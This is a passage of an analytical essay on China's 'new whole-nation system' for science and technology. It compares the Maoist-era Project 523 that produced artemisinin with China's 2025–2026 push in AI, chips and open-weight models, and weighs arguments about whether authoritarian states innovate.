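The whole-nation system has always covered more than science. In *新型举国体制彰显中国制度和文化优势* ("The new whole-nation system shows the strengths of China's institutions and culture"), Ye, an economist at Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics, counts the Korean War and competitive sport among its successes. The new version is narrower. In *充分发挥新型举国体制优势* ("Make full use of the advantages of the new whole-nation system"), Qiushi (2025), the Party's main theoretical journal, describes it as a way of organising state and market forces to solve major scientific and technical problems that matter to the country.

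Xi and the Party's Central Committee set the goals, mainly through congress reports and five-year plans. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes the layers below them. Party commissions keep ministries and regions in line, and the ministries turn the goals into programmes and manage public research money. National laboratories, leading universities, state-owned companies and technology firms such as Huawei do the main research. In 2023 the Party added a Central Science and Technology Commission to coordinate the whole field, according to a 2024 commentary in *Fujian Daily*.

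Private companies, local governments, state policy banks and venture capital funds also take part. People's Daily (2025) gives an example in *如何发挥新型举国体制优势* ("How to use the advantages of the new whole-nation system"). Jiangsu Shentong, a private valve maker, had to decide whether to develop parts for the Hualong One, a Chinese nuclear reactor. Some managers worried about the uncertain market and high quality risks. After the company agreed, a research institute in Hefei helped it build a test rig, the city government found the land, and banks lent quickly for new equipment. This account comes from the company's president, so it is naturally favourable, but it shows how officials can reduce a firm's costs without ordering it to take part.

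In the same article, Mi Lei, founder of a venture capital fund that backs a rocket company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says state banks and government funds should lead in established strategic industries. He thinks private investors are better at picking teams in fields where nobody yet knows which technology will succeed.

Han's *发挥新型举国体制优势，支撑关键核心技术突破* ("Use the new whole-nation system to support breakthroughs in core technologies") contrasts the new system with Mao's planned economy, in which the government moved researchers and resources by administrative order. The state now plans and coordinates major research and guarantees resources for it, while the market is supposed to play the decisive part in allocating them. These two principles can conflict, and the market probably can't play a decisive part in a system built around Party priorities.

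Li Yin and Yu Wenhe (2023), public administration researchers at Fudan University, think China's past projects are a poor guide to the new whole-nation system. In *新型举国体制建设中如何借鉴发达国家经验* ("How to draw on developed countries' experience in building the new whole-nation system"), they say the old projects had one clear goal, a named person or body in charge, and little need to worry about cost. The new projects also have to create products and industries that can survive in a market. They study three US programmes as models, including a national semiconductor centre with a planned budget of $11 billion. By their description, Project 523 clearly belongs to the old system, and selling its drugs abroad was one of the things it did worst.

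### Where the term came from

The term "new whole-nation system" is older than Xi's leadership, although writers often treat the system as his invention. A web article from Huazhong University of Science and Technology credits one of the university's professors, Zhong Shuhua, with proposing a whole-nation system for science and technology in 2008. Some of his colleagues feared that this would take research back to the planned economy. The university has an obvious interest in the claim, but the article also records that the science ministry's office for major projects held a seminar in Shanghai on the "new whole-nation system" on 1 June 2011, the year before Xi became Party leader.

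In June 2014 Xi told China's two main science academies that the country must not lose the "magic weapon" of concentrating its strength. He used the full term in October 2015, when he explained the Party's proposals for the next five-year plan. Tu won her Nobel Prize the same month, but the prize is unlikely to have inspired the phrase, given the 2011 seminar. The passage Qiushi quotes from Xi also does not mention artemisinin.

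Officials began promoting the new system widely in 2019. In February Xi called the Chang'e-4 mission, the first landing on the far side of the Moon, a vivid example of building it. That autumn the Central Committee met and tied the system to core technologies. The Jamestown Foundation links the campaign to growing rivalry with the United States and the fear that China would lose access to foreign semiconductors and other technology. In September 2022 Xi's reform commission approved a document on the system. Ye writes that the term first appeared in that document, but it had appeared at least eleven years earlier.

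### The usual precedents

Officials and scholars usually illustrate the system with the same few achievements. These are the examples in five accounts of it:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Qiushi | Atomic bomb and satellite programme, crewed space flight, high-speed rail, lunar exploration |
| People's Daily | Atomic bomb and satellite programme, crewed space flight, space science, the Hualong One reactor, ion membranes |
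| *Fujian Daily* | Moon and Mars missions, space station, Chinese-built airliner, high-speed rail |
| Li Yin and Yu Wenhe | Atomic bomb and satellite programme, synthetic insulin, a 10,000-ton hydraulic press |
| Jamestown Foundation, on official claims | Lunar missions, satellite navigation, Chinese-built airliner, quantum communications, deep-sea exploration, pandemic response |

Artemisinin isn't on any of these lists, even though it led to China's first Nobel Prize in science for research done in the country. Most of the examples are large engineering projects whose goals planners could specify in advance. Qiushi says the lunar programme involved about 3,000 organisations and nearly 100,000 people, far more than Project 523 did. But insulin is on one list, so size can't be the whole explanation. Artemisinin may be an awkward example because the public knows it as one woman's discovery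 and a Swiss company marketed the main combination drug internationally.

### How the doctrine reached AI

Official policy links artemisinin to AI only indirectly, through the whole-nation system. State media credit the drug to that system, and Xi wants to use an updated version of it for AI. His two main statements on the subject, in April 2025 and July 2026, don't mention artemisinin or Project 523.

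On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said China must make full use of the new whole-nation system and be self-reliant in developing AI. He wanted the country to focus on mastering high-end chips and foundational software. He also called for companies to lead innovation, working with universities, research institutes and users. He wanted new laws and early warning systems to deal with AI's risks.

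Xi's remarks on chips and software matter because the Party's next major document didn't list AI itself as a core technology. In October 2025 the Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs under the new system. The fields it named, as quoted in People's Daily, were integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The wording leaves room for others, but the emphasis fits the official idea of a core technology as one where dependence on foreigners is dangerous. For example, a Chinese company can train its own model and still need imported chips to run it.

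Xi returned to the theme on 9 February 2026, when he visited a Beijing technology park on his first regional inspection of the year. About a thousand companies there work on operating systems, databases, servers and related products. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported for Xinhua that he looked at displays of AI and robots, then appealed to China's ability to concentrate its strength.

The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the national legislature approved in March, gave AI much more space. *China lays down tech supremacy challenge* (Armstrong, 2026) summarises press reports that the plan repeated the call for extraordinary measures on semiconductors, machine tools and software, and added a chapter on "digital intelligence". It also cites an analysis from The Diplomat, an Asian affairs magazine, that found about 13 references to AI for every one to integrated circuits. The analysis concluded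 that China was aiming for the whole system around the chip, including models, cloud computing and applications.

On 8 July 2026 Xi went further and named AI as a field for major state projects. Speaking to a national meeting of scientists, he put it first among the frontier fields, ahead of quantum technology and the life sciences, and placed integrated circuits in a separate group of priority sectors. He credited the new whole-nation system with giving China considerable experience in organised research, according to the full speech in *Hubei Daily* (2026). Xinlu Liang (2026) reported in *Xi calls for innovation system overhaul to beat China's global tech rivals* that he called the situation created by AI's rise "pressing".

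Xi also openly criticized parts of the system. China's research spending had grown by an average of 10% a year from 2021 to 2025, when it reached 2.8% of GDP and for the first time exceeded the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yet he said original innovation was still too weak in some fields, and in Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) he complains of "wasteful spending and inefficient duplication". He told regions not to chase fashionable fields blindly or copy one another, and promised to punish corruption in project applications and equipment purchases.

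## What the case shows about authoritarian science and about AI

### What one success can refute

The claim that science fails under authoritarian rule can mean that authoritarian states can't produce original science, or that they produce it less often than free ones. Artemisinin refutes the first claim, because a one-party state discovered this new kind of drug in its own laboratories during the Cultural Revolution. But one drug can't show how often authoritarian states make such discoveries.

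In *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (Lind, 2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind recalls that Western scholars mostly thought authoritarian rule was incompatible with innovation when China launched its plan for high-tech industry, Made in China 2025, a decade ago. Many observers expected China to remain a "copycat nation".

The usual reasons for this view justify expecting less innovation, but not none. Lind takes the main one from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who called it the "king's dilemma". Censorship, repression and corruption keep a regime in power but stifle new ideas, while allowing the free movement and open information that help innovation may also strengthen the regime's opponents.

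The economist Daron Acemoglu applied similar reasoning to Xi's China in a 2022 column for Project Syndicate. He thought that leaders surrounded by yes-men would make bigger mistakes, and that after the crackdowns of 2021, technology companies had become more interested in pleasing officials than in innovating. He, Jie Zhou and David Yang had found that many Chinese academics chose topics to please their deans and department heads, and that the quality of research seemed to suffer. He also recalled how Soviet science had dazzled some Westerners in the 1950s and 1960s. By the 1970s the Soviet Union was clearly falling behind, because it couldn't innovate across many sectors.

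Acemoglu's argument is compatible with Project 523, since a state can do brilliant work in a few favoured fields and still fall behind overall. The pressure to please superiors may also have done less harm here than usual. Li and Zhang record that Tu's 1972 report to the Nanjing meeting credited Mao Zedong Thought in its title, but the results depended on counting the parasites left in mice, which flattery couldn't change.

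### Was Tu an outlier?

Fu and Cianciolo argue that the Party needed its scientific elite for some purposes, including medicine that also served foreign relations. They therefore reject the popular idea that Maoist China was simply hostile to scientists. They also note that in the 1950s, before the Cultural Revolution, the state put biomedical researchers to work on making Chinese medicine scientific. By the 1960s many specialists at the institutes of Chinese medicine knew both traditions, and Tu trained in those years.

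Li and Zhang go further and credit organised collaboration with making up for China's poor equipment. The courses on measuring artemisinin are a good example. In February 1977, the national 523 office brought staff from the three institutes that had isolated the compound, and from 15 other units, to Shandong to compare methods of measuring the artemisinin in a sample. At a second course in Beijing that September, participants improved a method based on ultraviolet light, checked it on different instruments, and agreed that it was accurate enough for both the raw material and finished medicines. Producing a reliable drug requires this kind of tedious work.

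These are good explanations of how one field escaped the general damage, but they don't show that the damage was small. If the Party protected scientists only when it needed them, those it didn't need had no such protection.

Yanzhong Huang, a global health specialist, made roughly this objection in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tu Youyou*, soon after the Nobel announcement. He called Tu an outlier. By his count, only two drugs from the Mao era won recognition abroad as innovative: artemisinin and dimercaptosuccinic acid, a treatment for heavy-metal poisoning. He accepted that Project 523 mobilised resources well and gave its staff a sense of common purpose. But he thought that political turmoil and Mao's anti-intellectualism left little room for inspiration in other fields, and that Tu's discovery owed more to serendipity than to the system. He added that Chinese scientists had independently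 developed about forty chemical drugs since 1986, but that most were copies in clinical terms.

Huang's count is useful because it isn't limited to artemisinin. It would be more useful if he also gave a comparable figure for a democracy as poor as China was under Mao. Recognition abroad also depends on publishing discoveries and selling them, and Mao's government was bad at both. The count therefore partly measures China's isolation, which Huang blames for keeping discoveries from foreign markets.

 

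Zhang Nan also stresses how much luck the search involved. But testing thousands of samples makes a lucky find more likely, so the luck doesn't count against the system as clearly as Huang suggests. Zhang himself ends by praising large-scale collaboration.

### The missions that failed

China ran other nationwide medical campaigns in the same period. Zhang describes three: one against chronic bronchitis, one against coronary heart disease, and one to turn gossypol, a compound from cotton plants, into a contraceptive. All three failed, the first two because the diseases had too many causes and the third because gossypol was too toxic.

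The gossypol campaign looked like a success for years, and a historian who relied on official awards would have counted it as one. In 1985 a national review of family-planning research passed all 21 projects before it, and the gossypol work received a ministry-level award. Soon afterwards, toxicologists advising the WHO judged the compound too toxic to develop. In 1986 the WHO and China's health ministry stopped funding research on it.

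Suppose a government runs 30 independent missions. If each has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If each has a 20% chance, the probability is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or about 99.9%. The government would probably have a famous success to celebrate in either case, so estimating its success rate requires counting the failures as well.

Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely, and then learns only that at least one mission succeeded, should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to just 56%. The total number of successes would be much more informative, because the higher rate produces six successes on average and the lower rate one and a half. Neither Huang nor Zhang attempts a full count for Mao's China. Artemisinin and Zhang's three failures make one success in four, but Zhang chose the failures to illustrate risk, and an official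 could cite synthetic insulin and the atomic bomb as further successes.

A full count would still need a comparison with other countries. The closest is the US Army's similar mission at Walter Reed, which also produced a widely used drug, but it doesn't isolate the effect of authoritarian rule. The case is therefore better evidence about mission science than about dictatorship. The purges and the ban on publishing, which were specific to Mao's China, mostly slowed the work. The health ministry's refusal to let Tu's institute leave the project did help, but a democratic government can also order its own laboratories to continue.

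### Smart authoritarianism

Lind's theory of "smart authoritarianism" describes how an authoritarian state can innovate more regularly. China's leaders learned partly from Singapore and replaced much of their open repression with subtler censorship and digital surveillance. They also gave universities and private companies more freedom and spent heavily on research and education. Lind notes that China now ranks tenth in the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Japan, Germany and France.

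This is very different from Mao's model, which relied on mass campaigns, had no private technology companies and cut scientists off from the world. If Lind is right, China became innovative largely by abandoning the conditions under which Project 523 operated. Her evidence challenges the claim that authoritarian states innovate less often, but it does not support Mao's approach to science.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, Lind says that smart authoritarianism knowingly gives up some growth in return for control. She doesn't say that autocracies are better at innovation. She expects to learn of much waste and corruption in China's huge spending on semiconductors, and she thinks the verdict on AI is "still very much out".

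In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a review of her book, Bequelin (2026) doubts that "low-intensity repression" fairly describes a state whose crackdown in Xinjiang may have amounted to crimes against humanity, according to the United Nations. He gives other reasons for China's rise, including its huge domestic market, its entrepreneurial diaspora and its luck in being a cheap exporter during globalisation. South Korea and Taiwan modernised in similar ways, and he thinks the type of government made little difference. His most important objection is that authoritarianism may look successful only because China is. Generalising from a single very successful mission such as Project 523 raises the same problem.

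Bequelin also quotes Lind's view that China has excelled at "process innovation", meaning better ways of making and selling things, but been weaker at invention based on science. Artemisinin was an invention of the second kind, so Lind's case for modern China and the case for Project 523 are partly about different achievements.

### Project 523 and frontier AI

Chinese AI is strong enough in 2026 to make the comparison worthwhile. On 16 July the startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within a day overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for front-end coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot also published the model's weights, the 2.8 trillion numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power could run it. Chinese models still generally trail the best American ones, but Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source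 AI* says they offer roughly 90% of the capability for a fraction of the cost.

Companies built these models and make many of their own strategic choices, whereas under Project 523 an office gave institutes their tasks. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, turned to open weights after seeing the fame DeepSeek had won with them. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but has kept one of the strongest for paying customers.

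Defenders of the Chinese approach can accept this difference. Cheung and Wang quote Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describing a path in which the government sets the stage, the market operates and researchers tackle the hard problems. This is close to the official account of the new whole-nation system. But the more defenders stress the market's role, the weaker Project 523 is as evidence for the system.

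Project 523 also had a clearer goal than AI developers have. It needed a drug that cured resistant malaria, and everyone could recognise one. AI development has no such endpoint, since a country can aim for the most capable model, the most widely used one or independence from foreign suppliers. China is doing better on some of these than on others.

Tu's group could test extracts cheaply on infected mice, and it tested more than 380. Similarly, AI developers can often use a computer to check answers in code and mathematics. Both kinds of test can mislead. Pepper did well in mice but failed in patients, and a model with a high benchmark score may do poorly in real work. Safety is harder to test. The Wire China warns that there are no reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so a government may misjudge which models are safe to release.

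Cheap tests also let many teams work in parallel, which saved Project 523 when Beijing's supply of the drug failed. Training a leading AI model costs far too much for dozens of institutes to each train their own. Cheung and Wang put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology firms and under $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents. They also report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind.

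Scarcity may be the best reason to concentrate resources, as a defender could argue, but it also makes the choice of what to back much more important. Project 523 could recover from neglecting qinghao for years because extracts were cheap and other people could look at the plant again.

Open weights restore some of the parallel work. *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that outside developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen. Adapting a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one, but someone still has to pay for the original.

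Scarce equipment was a smaller problem for Project 523 than it is for AI developers. The project needed advanced X-ray equipment only after the drug had worked in patients, whereas AI developers need advanced chips from the start. On 16 November 2026, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to these chips. Estimates of the effect vary. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites the four-month figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. Liang's figure of two years refers to computing power.

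Chinese AI has so far been almost the opposite of Project 523 on secrecy. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi called for encouraging open source, but also for early warning and emergency response systems. In October, however, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The controls would cover models that companies deploy abroad, but not models running in China that users abroad access over the internet. Within a week of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

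Export controls would leave Chinese laboratories free to learn from one another, which Project 523's scientists could do only at meetings. Cheung and Wang report that officials have also discussed a tougher measure, treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Researchers who feared prosecution would probably share less within China too.

### Learning from American models

Project 523 had no better foreign drug to copy, whereas Chinese AI developers can learn from stronger foreign models. People disagree about how much they have gained from distilling those models, which means training their own models on the stronger models' outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from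 OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) calls the practice theft. Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

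If the US official is right, the strength of Chinese models is better evidence of skilful catching up than of original science. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle originality and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the USCC study credits Chinese laboratories with advances in model design and training that are now industry standards. So some of the work is original, though nobody can say how much of the progress came from it.

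### Chips and basic software

Project 523 is a better model for chips and basic software than for AI models. A chipmaker trying to replace an Nvidia product knows what it has to match, and engineers can measure speed, power use and the share of chips that work. The job can also be divided among different organisations, much as the 523 office divided the later work on artemisinin.

Liang said that Chinese products were quickly eroding the advantage of CUDA, the software platform that ties many developers to Nvidia's chips. Open weights help because Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model. But he also said that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that production capacity remained a constraint.

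The strongest case for state direction is that if foreign governments can cut off the supply of chips, a country may reasonably pay for domestic ones that no private investor would find worthwhile. Project 523 gives this argument some support, since North Vietnam's soldiers needed a drug whether or not anyone could profit from it. But the project is a poor guide to the cost, because a failed chip programme can waste billions of dollars, far more than the leaves and solvent lost on a failed extract.
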